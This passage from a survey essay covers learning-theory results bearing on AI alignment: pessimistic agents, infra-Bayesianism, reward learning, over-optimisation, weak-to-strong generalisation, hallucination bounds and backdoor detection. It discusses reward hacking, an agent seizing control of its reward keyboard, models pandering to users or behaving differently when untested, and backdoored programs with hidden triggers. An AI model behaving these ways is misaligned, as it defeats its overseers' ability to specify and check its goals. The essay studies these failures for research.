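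The paper's performance theorem guarantees that in the long run, with probability 1, the agent's expected future reward at least matches the mentor's or comes arbitrarily close to it, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

The safety theorem is about any event E that has never happened, such as the destruction of a company's only records. The designers don't need to define E or be able to recognise it. They only need a limit on how hard it would be to compute whether E has happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is then at most

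(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment. A second world-model copies the true environment until E happens and gives no reward after that, and c is the ratio of this model's probability to the true model's. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio. If β is high enough, the copy always remains among the models the agent considers. Any action that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers. This construction, which makes the agent cautious about new kinds of event, is almost the same as the one Leike and Hutter used in 2015 to keep AIXI doing nothing.

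Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose operators type the reward at a keyboard, and the agent is unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied they are or only on which keys somebody presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would evaluate that plan as if the reward depended on the operators' satisfaction, and so give it a low value. Cohen and Hutter don't claim that this argument is conclusive.

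The safety theorem requires β to be extremely close to 1. Suppose describing the catastrophe takes 100 bits, so c is about 2^−100, and the agent has observed its mentor long enough to assign the true model a probability close to 1. To keep the risk below one per cent, 1 − β must be less than 8 × 10^−33. Cohen has acknowledged that with β high enough for safety, the agent may always defer to its mentor, which would make it useless.

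One family of world-models shows how this could happen. Each copies the real world up to some step T and gives zero reward from then on, whatever the agent does. Specifying T takes little more than log₂T bits, so under a prior that favours short descriptions, such a model is less probable than the true one by a factor not enormously larger than T. With β as high as in the example, for every T up to at least a billion billion, the agent would have to consider the model for step T when it reached that step. Its worst-case reward would then be zero, so it would defer at each of those steps. This is compatible with the theorem that deferring eventually stops, because the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes.

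The safety guarantee also covers only the last action before the event. In one of the paper's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more often than the mentor does, so an observer who suspects a bias will eventually become 99 per cent sure of it, however high β is. The theorem still holds, because with a high β the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. Designers would also want to stop the agent from leading the mentor to the brink of a catastrophe. They can count reaching the brink as a separate event, but that event may be harder to compute than the catastrophe and so fall outside the theorem. There is also no practical algorithm for the agent unless its set of world-models is very simple.

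### Describing only part of the world

Delegative learning and the pessimistic agent both require realizability. A real agent can't satisfy it exactly, because the agent is a small part of the world it models. The problem is worse when that world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation finishes.

Kosoy and Appel's answer is infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy explained in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that it borrows from imprecise probability, which economists and decision theorists use when they can't justify a single probability for an event. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what will happen next, rather than the usual single distribution, and doesn't specify which one in the set is right.

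Suppose a household robot must carry a tray to the dining room. It can go through the garden, where it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Or it can use the hallway, where people are walking about. The robot can predict its own movements well, but all it knows about the people is that its chance of success in the hallway is between 50 and 95 per cent. That chance may change from day to day, and may even depend on how the robot behaved before. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would expect to succeed 72.5 per cent of the time in the hallway and would choose it. The infra-Bayesian rule compares worst cases, 50 per cent against 70, and chooses the garden. In symbols, if Ψ is the set of distributions and f is the reward, the value of an action is

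E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

The sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in a set is also in that set. This is natural here, because if the people could produce either a 50 or a 95 per cent chance, they could also toss a coin to decide between them.

The robot can learn by comparing several such hypotheses. A second hypothesis might put the robot's chance of success in the hallway between 80 and 95 per cent. If the people's behaviour always keeps the chance within this narrower range, both hypotheses are true, and a successful learner must do about as well as the better guarantee of 80 per cent. The robot therefore has to learn to use the hallway, even though it never finds out what determines the people's behaviour.

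A partial hypothesis is easier to get right, but the less it specifies, the weaker its guarantee. If the robot had only the first hypothesis, it could use the garden forever with no regret, even if the hallway worked 90 per cent of the time. If every hypothesis on the list is false, the robot has no guarantee.

The theory also deals with Newcomb's problem, which had occupied MIRI's circle for years. In this problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Kosoy told Will Petillo in a December 2023 interview that she regards this as a special case of non-realizability. The predictor simulates you, so your hypotheses can't include a complete simulation of it. She has shown that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in problems of this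 kind.

### Which hypotheses an agent can learn

The 2025 COLT paper by Appel and Kosoy turns this idea into a general theory of regret. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, sees an observation and calculates its reward. Each hypothesis assigns a convex set of distributions to every action. The environment may choose any distribution from the set that a true hypothesis assigns to the agent's action, and it may use the whole history to choose the most damaging one. The agent's regret is T times the best reward that hypothesis guarantees for a single round, minus the agent's total expected reward.

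Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with a guarantee, which a learner can more reasonably hope to match than the best fixed choice in hindsight. An earlier result shows that in some environments of this kind, regret relative to that choice must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Their central quantity extends the "decision-estimation coefficient" of Dylan Foster and colleagues, which measures how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn. A good action should either earn nearly as much as the true hypothesis guarantees or reveal that the agent's current estimate is wrong. Hypotheses are difficult when they fit the observations almost as well as the current estimate but guarantee more reward from some other action. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent can miss because of such hypotheses, even when it chooses its actions as well as possible. When hypotheses are sets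 of distributions, one can be consistent with everything another allows without the reverse being true, as the robot's vague hypothesis is with the narrower one.

Appel and Kosoy prove an upper bound on regret that depends on this coefficient and on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. Their estimation method imitates a prediction market, as logical induction does. They also prove a lower bound on regret that holds for every algorithm. Together, the bounds determine exactly which hypothesis classes are learnable at a power-law rate, meaning that regret grows no faster than T^k for some k below 1.

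The limits don't match, so the theory can show that a class is learnable without determining the best possible rate. After a million rounds, for example, a rate of T^0.5 gives 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of the rounds, while a rate of T^0.9 gives about 250,000, or 25 per cent.

The paper improves the bounds in two special cases. The first is an environment with S states and A actions, in which the agent plays T episodes of H steps each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the old bound was H² times the cube root of SAT², and the new one is H√(S³AT). For ten states, five actions and a million ten-step episodes, this is a drop from about 3.7 million to 0.7 million. The second is a problem in which rewards depend linearly on the hypothesis. The bound there now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square.

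It is an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in the first special case. The theory assumes that the agent knows how to calculate its reward from what it observes, so it does not address the problem of specifying what people want. It also does not deal with traps, because the same guarantee is available in every round regardless of earlier mistakes. Delegative learning handles traps but requires the true hypothesis to be on its list, whereas Appel and Kosoy's theory relaxes that requirement but excludes traps. UK AISI's open problem about regret is to find an algorithm that can handle both traps and a truth that is missing from its hypotheses.

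### Kosoy's case for theory first

These results belong to a larger programme that Kosoy first set out in 2018. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* aims at a general mathematical theory of agents, by which she means systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. It starts from AIXI and lists what AIXI lacks. A real agent has limited computing power, and it needs guarantees for the world it is in, not just on average over a prior. Its goals may depend on things it can't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria, whereas AIXI's goals depend only on its observations. AIXI also describes the universe from its own point of view, unlike theories in physics, which have no privileged observer. Finally, the theory should provide a way to recognise imperfect agents, including humans, and infer what they want.

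Some of these problems remain even without traps. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after typing a 40-bit password, and a wrong attempt sends it back to the start. Kosoy wants a regret bound that depends on the length of the environment's description and the time it takes to get from one state to another. Both are small here, but the agent has to try about 550 billion passwords on average. She suggests treating the password as random information that no agent could have inferred, and measuring regret only for the rest.

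Kosoy gives several reasons for putting theory first. If a design were proven to be aligned, its safety would depend only on whether the proof's assumptions hold. Some risk would remain, just as a secure encryption protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Experiments alone can't show how a system will behave at a new scale or with a new algorithm, because a trend may break at a point that the data don't reveal. Theory also supplies concepts that help people even without calculation, as heat and entropy help an engineer think about engines.

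The agenda includes a proposal for an aligned AI, called Physicalist Superimitation. For every hypothesis about the universe, the AI would work out which running computations are agents, and identify its user as the agent that interacts closely with it when it is first switched on. It would then infer the user's values from their behaviour before the AI had any influence, and pursue those values more effectively than the user could. Kosoy describes the proposal as fairly speculative, and none of its steps has a complete mathematical definition yet.

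One objection is that an AI with such guarantees might be too weak to compete with ordinary systems. Kosoy agrees that this matters, because she thinks safe systems must be powerful enough to defend people against dangerous ones. She believes that Physicalist Superimitation would lose little capability, since it pursues goals in the world directly and people don't have to understand its plans. But she accepts that the unusual goal and the precautions against traps may reduce its capability, and that a significant loss might be unavoidable. Nobody can measure this loss, because there is no working algorithm.

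Other critics object that the theory is too far from the neural networks developers build. Kosoy told Petillo that she leaves deep learning aside because nobody understands it mathematically, and described three ways her work could still be useful. Somebody may develop a theory of deep learning that fits with her theory of agents. Researchers may invent new algorithms that come with guarantees. Or engineers may build practical systems by analogy with simple ones they understand, as deep Q-learning follows an older algorithm that has a mathematical theory. She has also argued that any reasonable learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, must have low average regret under some natural prior, even if nobody can yet describe that prior.

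This last reply is weaker than it sounds, because the theory can't predict which of several equally well-fitting rules a network will learn until someone identifies the prior. Some alignment researchers also suspect that a system able to invent new concepts must pursue goals of its own while it learns. If they are right, a useful regret bound would have to account for those goals explicitly, which standard proofs don't do.

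The programme also needs time. In the 2023 interview, Kosoy expected AI that could threaten human survival to be several decades away, and progress since then makes that estimate look long. One reader of the agenda has argued that faster progress makes the agenda more valuable, because someone has to decide what many automated alignment researchers should work on. Another reader thought that safety work based on AIXI was overrated compared with efforts to automate alignment research.

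A small group has taken up the work. By the agenda's own account, Gergely Szűcs has applied the theory to quantum mechanics and studied rewards that an agent can't observe. Under Kosoy's supervision, Hanna Gabor worked on bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents and Ali Cataltepe worked on measuring computation time. The charity ALTER announced a prize for work on the agenda. There are also introductory lectures and texts, such as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. Kosoy has repeatedly said that she has more problems ready than researchers to work on them. In 2023 she also acknowledged that her research had little contact with experiments and that she had not yet started the experimental group she planned.

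### The argument that most algorithms were already safe

Shai Shalev-Shwartz co-wrote a well-known textbook on learning theory. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) asked why most people who build AI systems ignored the alignment problem. Part of their answer was that the usual definition of the problem is too broad. Suppose self-driving cars work exactly as intended, but professional drivers lose their jobs and riots follow. The designers didn't want this bad outcome, so the definition counts the cars as misaligned, and by that standard every technology is unsafe.

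They proposed separating two kinds of harm. Misalignment is strategic if the learner changes the world while optimising its reward, and agnostic if the learner only studies the world during training and the harm follows later, as with the riots. In their view, only the strategic kind is a problem specific to AI.

Their example of strategic misalignment is a fleet of cars that keeps learning on the road. Its reward favours driving at the legal speed, without accidents or sudden movements. One day all the cars stop. The passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive smoothly up and down the motorway with nobody inside. The designers forgot to specify that people should be able to use the service.

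Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the distinction precise by defining a verifier, a function that classifies a sequence of world states as acceptable or unacceptable. A learner is non-strategic if it trains in a separate environment, such as a simulator, and the policy it learns produces acceptable sequences there with probability at least 1 − δ. They then prove that all learning from a fixed collection of data is non-strategic, including training an image classifier or training a language model to predict text.

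The proof is short. In learning from data, each state consists of an example and its correct answer, and the learner's output does not affect which example comes next. The verifier sees only the states, so its verdict is the same whatever the learner outputs. If the data are acceptable, every possible learner passes.

This makes the theorem very weak. A medical classifier that called every tumour harmless would pass, because the verifier has no access to its diagnoses. The clean-up program would also pass, because it learnt from a fixed set of labelled files, and its deletion of the second office's only copies would count as a side effect rather than a problem of AI. There is good reason to separate a learner's strategy from the distant consequences of technology, but the definition covers only what happens during training, while alignment researchers are mainly worried about what the finished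 system does afterwards.

A second theorem covers reinforcement learning in a simulator. If a person examines ln(1/ν)/δ randomly chosen sequences and finds nothing wrong, then with probability at least 1 − ν the policy is acceptable in the simulator at least 1 − δ of the time. A one per cent failure rate with 99 per cent confidence requires 461 sequences. The reasoning is the same as in the simplest PAC bound, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the real world if the policy behaves differently there.

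The person must also be able to recognise a bad sequence, which may not always be possible, according to the paper. It gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that learns to make people happy and discovers that less intelligent people are happier, so it gradually encourages carelessness. Nobody reading its conversations would notice the decline.

Later systems have supported the paper's warnings more than its reassurance. In April 2020 the paper predicted that neither learning from data nor learning from experience would lead to general intelligence just by using more data and computing power. It warned that the danger lay in combining the two, and gave the example of a company that trains a chatbot on text from the web and then improves it by reinforcement learning. Developers now build assistants in broadly this way, although they do much of the reinforcement learning before release,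 using stored requests and automated scores. Under the paper's definitions, that part is training in a simulator, and its safety depends on people being able to recognise bad behaviour. Chatbots that pander to their users show that people can fail to recognise it.

The paper offers no reassurance about systems that developers allow to keep learning from their effects on real users. It describes reinforcement learning in the real world as "not safe" and calls for more alignment research before anyone allows it. So even by the paper's own account, the claim that most algorithms were free of the problem applied to the methods of 2020 and does not carry over to today's assistants.

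The two sides made little use of each other's work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cited Yudkowsky, Soares and the machine-learning agenda by Taylor and her co-authors, but only as background to a problem they wanted to redefine. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* recommends Shalev-Shwartz's textbook as a source on learning without realizability but does not mention his paper on alignment.

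## 2022 to 2026: theorems about preference training, weak supervision and hallucination

Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter studied agents that nobody can yet build. Other theorists studied methods and failures that developers already knew from practice, such as training on people's preferences, supervision by a weaker judge, and made-up facts. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) also used PAC learning to study hidden behaviour in trained models. Apart from debate, theory has come closest to safety work in these cases, so they are useful for judging whether it gave alignment researchers problems, methods, or a theorem that a safety argument depends on.

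### What comparisons reveal about a reward

In RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually assume that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer a to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, a), and the chance that a person prefers a to b is

e^r(x,a) / (e^r(x,a) + e^r(x,b)).

How often people prefer the answer with the higher reward depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 1 means they prefer it 73 per cent of the time, a gap of 2 means 88 per cent, and a gap of 5 means 99.3 per cent. Developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to the recorded choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

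Even unlimited comparisons leave the reward partly undetermined. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, and people prefer one answer to another 73 per cent of the time. The rewards could be 3 and 2, or −7 and −8, because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The data therefore show which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough to send. This does no harm if the model only has to choose between the answers, but it matters if a developer wants the system to consult a doctor whenever the reward is low. For that, people would also have to compare the answers with "consult a doctor".

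The fitted reward also reproduces any consistent bias in people's choices, such as a liking for flattery, however many comparisons there are.

### Skalse's theory of reward learning

Joar Skalse, whose criticism of singular learning theory appeared earlier, has tried to build a general theory of such problems. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he asks whether RLHF would arrive at a good reward if it ran forever, how many examples it would need, and how badly it would fail if its assumptions about people were slightly wrong. Skalse turned to formal learning theory because he wants quantitative guarantees whose assumptions others can check. He doesn't think experiments alone can give adequate assurance about very powerful systems.

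It is hard to define when two rewards are similar, because the numerical difference between them is an unreliable measure. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces very different numbers but exactly the same preferences, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal and can lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse's work includes a better measure of the distance between rewards.

In 2022 Skalse and three colleagues proved a theorem about reward hacking, in which a system does well on a stand-in for what people want but badly on what they actually want. They called a stand-in hackable if some change in behaviour raises the stand-in reward and lowers the true one. If an agent may mix its actions in any proportions, every stand-in is hackable unless one of the two rewards never varies or both rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

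Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1.8 and 2, and stand-in rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Both rewards rank the answers in the same order. An agent that always gives the middle answer earns a true reward of 1.8 and a stand-in reward of 1. If it instead gives the best answer 60 per cent of the time and the worst 40 per cent, its stand-in reward rises to 1.2 and its true reward falls to 1.2.

This is a strict definition of hacking. In this example, an agent that fully maximised the stand-in would always give the best answer, which is what people want. The theorem therefore shows that a gain on a stand-in does not guarantee a real gain, but it doesn't measure the likely harm.

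A later paper on Skalse's list, subtitled *Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*, is closer to the practical problem. A reward model can be right about almost every answer in its data and badly overrate one rare answer, and further training will then push the AI toward that answer. Skalse has also studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. His analysis suggests that mild errors in the assumed link between people's wishes and their behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

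This work passes the first test of influence, since an alignment researcher is asking alignment questions in the form that learning theorists gave them. It covers only the choice of the right goal. Skalse acknowledges that it gives almost no help with inner alignment, which is whether a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on, and that this may be the larger problem. He thought that with more attention the field could have a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" in one to three years.

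### Over-optimisation and the coverage of the data

Training a language model against a learned reward often improves it at first and then makes it worse, even while its reward score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. The reward model was trained on answers typical of an earlier version of the language model, called the reference model. As training moves the new model away from those answers, it gives unfamiliar ones that the reward model may score wrongly.

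The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Developers maximise

expected learned reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the new model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. A larger β holds the new model closer to the old one.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, asked whether over-optimisation is unavoidable when the data are incomplete, or whether existing algorithms use the data badly. The team included Dylan Foster, whose theory of regret Appel and Kosoy later extended. The team measured how well the data cover a model with a coverage coefficient, C, which averages the same probability ratio without the logarithm. If a model always gives an answer that the reference model gives half the time, C is 2. If the reference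 model gives that answer once in 2,000 times, C is 2,000, and the data will contain very few comparisons involving that answer.

Ideally, the number of comparisons needed to do nearly as well as some target model would depend only on how well the data cover that target. Earlier theorists had shown that standard methods can instead need enough data to cover every model that training might produce. Huang and colleagues proved that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent this, and illustrated the problem with four possible answers to one prompt:

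| Answer | How often the reference model gives it | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent but rare | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad and rare | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Bad and common | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

These frequencies are for 1,000 comparisons. The chance that neither rare answer appears in the data is about one in seven, and the true and mistaken rewards then fit the data equally well. No method could then learn to give the excellent answer, but a good method should at least give the adequate one. If the learner chooses the mistaken reward and β is 0.05, the KL-regularised model gives the rare bad answer 96 per cent of the time. A stronger penalty helps in this example, but Huang and colleagues constructed a more elaborate one in which no value of β gives a comparable guarantee.

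Their remedy adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Ignoring constant factors, training with the KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to e^(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. The new penalty limits the factor to 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million for the KL penalty and 21 for the new one. In the four-answer example, the chi-squared model gives the rare bad answer about 0.5 per cent of the time and the adequate one 99 per cent of the time. This is a form of pessimism, like that of Cohen and Hutter's agent, because high scores supported by few data have little effect on the model.

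The method needs only a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular algorithm that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm, and limits extreme values. Huang and colleagues tried it on a one-billion-parameter model that summarised online posts, and used GPT-4o to judge its summaries against a baseline.

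| β | Passes through the data | Wins, chi-squared method | Wins, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings in the first row, the difference is too small to be significant. The new method is much better when the penalty is weak or training is long, as the theory predicts.

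The guarantee needs about C × ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² comparisons, where Π is the set of models that training can choose from and ε is the permitted loss of reward. It assumes realizability, which means that Π contains the ideal regularised model. The constant also grows like e^(4R), which is about 485 million for a reward range of 5. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 5 means that people prefer the better answer 99.3 per cent of the time, and it takes many comparisons to measure a gap that large. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits their preferences. Huang and colleagues proved that covering the target is then no longer enough, however many comparisons the learner has.

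This method is a serious candidate for the second test because it came out of learning theory and developers could run it now. However, the published trial was small, and evidence that makers of large models have adopted it is lacking.

### A narrower meaning of "alignment"

Huang and colleagues use "the alignment problem" to mean finding, from a fixed set of comparisons, a language model whose average reward is within ε of a target model's. Much of the theory of RLHF uses "alignment" in this way, as does the 2026 COLT paper on keeping the best of several answers.

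The older meaning includes how a system behaves in situations absent from training, but in the narrow task the prompts always come from the same source. The narrow task also treats people's preferences as correct by definition, each answer as a separate decision, and no answer as permanently harmful. A model could meet the guarantee and still pander to its users, or behave differently once it recognised that nobody was testing it.

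Some of this work is still relevant to the wider problem. A system that finds high-scoring answers outside its data is a simple case of the failure that Yudkowsky and others feared. The coverage coefficient gives a measurable condition for that failure, which most accounts of it lack. But the theory helps only when the failure comes from missing comparisons, and better coverage can't correct people's mistaken preferences. Theorems of this kind have influenced the study of one training method, but counting papers with "alignment" in the title would exaggerate their influence on the rest of the field.

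### Students that outdo their teachers

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Jan Leike simulated this with a small model in place of the human. They trained a model at the level of GPT-2 on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 usually did better than the smaller model, even though the training rewarded it for copying that model's mistakes. OpenAI called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

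The team measured success by the "performance gap recovered". If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 per cent, and the same student trained on correct answers 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when the training method gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers. Simple training on the weak labels recovered much less, which the team took as a sign that RLHF might work poorly on superhuman models.

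Theorists soon took up the puzzle. The bibliography of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) lists four papers on it from the 2025 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) uses OpenAI's measure in a theory of linear regression, a far simpler setting than the one OpenAI studied. An experiment that safety researchers had designed for their own reasons thus became a standard problem for mathematicians. This is influence from alignment on theory, whereas the first test is for influence in the opposite direction.

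*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the earlier explanations by the advantage they attribute to the student. The student may be able to represent more than the teacher, have stronger regularisation, or stop training before it has learned all the teacher's errors.

Stopping early is the easiest of these to work through. Suppose the teacher's labels combine a correct broad pattern with incorrect fine detail. In simple models, training for a time t teaches the student a share 1 − e^(−λt) of each component, where λ is larger for patterns that are easier for the student to learn. If λ is 1 for the broad pattern and 0.01 for the detail, at t = 5 the student has learnt 99.3 per cent of the broad pattern and 4.9 per cent of the incorrect detail. At t = 500 it has learnt 99.3 per cent of the incorrect detail too. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization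 in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a similar cutoff in networks whose first layer is random and fixed. There, the student copies the teacher's simpler components, and the rest barely move from their starting values.

A student can also gain by averaging out noise. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that if most of the teacher's error comes from fitting random quirks of a small data set, a suitable student can always improve faster with more data than the teacher. In some cases the student reaches the best possible rate even though the part of the teacher's error due to noise doesn't shrink at all.

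The student doesn't need to be stronger than the teacher to outperform it. In the active-bottleneck paper, both have the same capacity and training rule, with no regularisation or early stopping. But the student is trained on a limited number of labelled examples, so it can copy only part of the teacher. It does better than the teacher if that part contains most of the truth and little of the error.

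All these mechanisms require the teacher's mistakes to be harder to learn than the truth. *Accuracy Is Not Value* recommends in its subtitle choosing supervisors by "what the student inherits". As the example shows, a teacher with many errors in fine detail can be a better supervisor than one with fewer errors that follow a simple pattern. Human mistakes may well follow a simple pattern. A liking for flattery is easy to learn, and predicting what people will wrongly approve of may be especially easy for a strong model trained on a great deal of human writing. The OpenAI team raised this concern about its own experiment in 2023.

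Most of the theorems also concern linear models or shallow networks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theories did not derive from training how the internal features of weak and strong models differ, and studies two-layer networks to do so. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about the test tasks from web text, so the weak labels may only have affected which of its existing abilities it used. It is uncertain whether they would have the same effect on abilities that no human text demonstrates.

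### Why trained models make up facts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower bound on how often a model hallucinates after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

The proof starts from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose you collect a large sample of statements about people's birthdays, and 20 per cent of them concern facts that appear exactly once. Using this method, you would estimate that about 20 per cent of future statements will concern facts missing from your sample.

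A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance. A calibrated model must therefore reserve about 20 per cent of its probability for birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to tell which unseen statements are true. For every person there are 364 or so wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all the reserved probability goes to false statements. With n training documents, and with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

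hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

For a million documents, the last term is less than one percentage point. The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document has at most one fact, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

The bound applies only to arbitrary facts. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, and article titles normally appear in many places, so the bound does not imply that a model will make up either. The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable, despite the paper's title. Kalai and Vempala explain that developers can reduce it with later training, though this makes the model less calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" to every unfamiliar birthday is more honest but poorly calibrated in this sense, because that answer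 is rare in ordinary text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised the argument by reducing it to classification, the oldest subject in learning theory. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and use the language model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If many errors pass, the model must often generate errors, since each of those has a probability above 1/E. If many valid statements fail, the model gives them too little probability, and a calibrated model has to put the remainder mostly on errors. Therefore

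error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

Anything that makes classification hard also makes hallucination likely. Random facts have a high VC dimension, so learning them takes a very large number of examples. For facts seen once, the 2025 theorem also covers prompts and training data that contain "I don't know". If 20 per cent of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 19 per cent of the time. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 per cent, because the correction terms are larger.

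### Whether the scoreboards changed

Kalai and colleagues gave a different explanation for why hallucinations persist after later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, and only one could give any credit for admitting uncertainty.

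They proposed telling the model in the question how much confidence it needs. For a threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If t is 75 per cent, the cost is 3, and a model gains on average by answering only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which show how much the scoring matters:

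| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 if errors cost 0 | If errors cost 1 | If errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini wins under ordinary scoring even though it is wrong almost three times as often.

In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested a simple remedy on leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Across 4,326 questions, every model made fewer errors but also scored lower on accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

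At least one new evaluation, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cites the argument as a reason for its design. It asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions and subtracted a point for every wrong answer. Only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 36 per cent accuracy, ahead of GPT-5, which had 39 per cent accuracy but gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 81 per cent of the questions it did not get right. One weakness of the scoring is that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The testing company Artificial Analysis has since released an updated version, which still penalises errors.

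This is an influence on testing, though a smaller one than Kalai and colleagues wanted. They argued that extra hallucination tests would achieve little while the established benchmarks still rewarded guessing, and AA-Omniscience is an extra test. Jackson and colleagues also took their scoring from an earlier suggestion in the SimpleQA paper. As for training, OpenAI's announcement mentions continuing work to reduce errors but no change that resulted from the theorem. GPT-5 came out before Kalai and colleagues' paper, so its lower error rate isn't evidence of the paper's influence.

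The argument for penalising errors also doesn't need the lower bound. It depends on the observation that guessing never lowers a score under right-or-wrong marking, which Kalai and colleagues call trivial to prove. Vempala presented the two parts together in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk at an event of the safety organisation FAR.AI, but the case for changing the scoreboards would be just as strong if the theorem about pretraining were wrong. The work therefore fails the strictest test of influence, even though it may be the best-known recent use of learning theory on a problem that ordinary users notice.

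### Finding hidden behaviour

Christiano's ARC returned to the problem in Yudkowsky's Context Change argument, that a system may behave well until some rare signal appears. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu, turns a version of this problem into a game. An attacker changes a clean program's behaviour on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and on no more than a small share ε of inputs overall. A defender receives a program and an input and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

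Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed depends on the VC dimension d of the class of programs, much as in PAC learning. Defence is possible when ε is much smaller than 1/d. The proof uses a voting method that Steve Hanneke and other learning theorists published in 2022.

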